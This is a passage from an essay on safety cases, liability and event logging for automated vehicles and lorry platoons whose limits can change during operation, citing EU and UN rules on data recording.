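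An example from Werling and colleagues suggests how a car maker might obtain approval for something similar. Simulation showed that vehicles cutting in from a congested lane made the risk too high. Lowering the general speed limit would have solved the problem but made the system available much less often. The engineers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The car can therefore go faster when that traffic does, under a rule that engineers tested before release. The example is simplified, and BMW's approved system may not contain this rule.

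Nuclear regulators have gone further in accepting that a safety case may change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes joint principles from the Canadian, British and American regulators. They say that assurance should be proportionate to risk, that operators should check an AI system's performance for drift, and that documentation should develop with the system. The principles cover how closely operators must monitor such a system, but not how far it may relax a limit.

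### Who answers for a limit that the system set

Nobody chose a gap of 23 m for a particular trip. The manufacturer approved the formula, the haulage company entered the load, a workshop maintained the brakes and another manufacturer certified the leading lorry. If the lorries collide, each of these parties can blame another.

The manufacturer of the lorry that calculated the gap should answer first, because it decided which information the lorry would trust and how much an error would matter. It may be able to show that the haulage company entered a false load. But if false loads were foreseeable, the manufacturer chose to rely on a single record when it designed the lorry. Responsibility for monitoring must also be settled before release. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy point out that the necessary data may be spread among fleet owners, workshops, manufacturers and private owners, sometimes in different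 countries, so one organisation must be responsible for collecting it.

The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, gives manufacturers another reason to keep records. It treats software as a product, and a court may presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

UN Regulation No. 157 requires a recorder that stores events such as switching the system on or off and asking the driver to take over. Investigators can use it to establish who was driving, but not why the system kept a certain distance. To reconstruct that decision, they would need:

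- the versions of the software, the rules and the certificates in use
- the load, road condition, radio delay and partner guarantees that the system used, with their sources and times
- the result of each monitor, including any that gave no result
- the limit that the system chose, the rule that produced it and the gap the lorry actually kept

From the last item alone, investigators would learn only that the gap was 23 m and that the system rated it as sufficient. The other items would also show that the system had used an assumed mass of 20 tonnes, taken from a freight record that nobody had checked against the scales. The lorries' clocks also have to agree, because at 25 m/s a half-second difference shifts one lorry by 12.5 m in the reconstruction, more than half the gap.

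Such a log needs little storage: fifty values of eight bytes each, recorded ten times a second, take up about 14 megabytes an hour. Camera images need far more, so a manufacturer may want to keep only some of them. If the car keeps images only when a monitor raises an alarm, it could delete the ones that would explain an accident, because there may be no alarm when perception misses a pedestrian. Keeping the last few minutes at all times, and saving them after any impact or hard braking, would cover most accidents. The car would also need to save some images at random to capture any near misses that nobody noticed.

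The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers of machinery with self-evolving behaviour to make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. A log of the safety software versions installed after the sale has to be available for five years. If a limit changes during operation, investigators would need both records, because the same measurements can lead to a different limit after an update.
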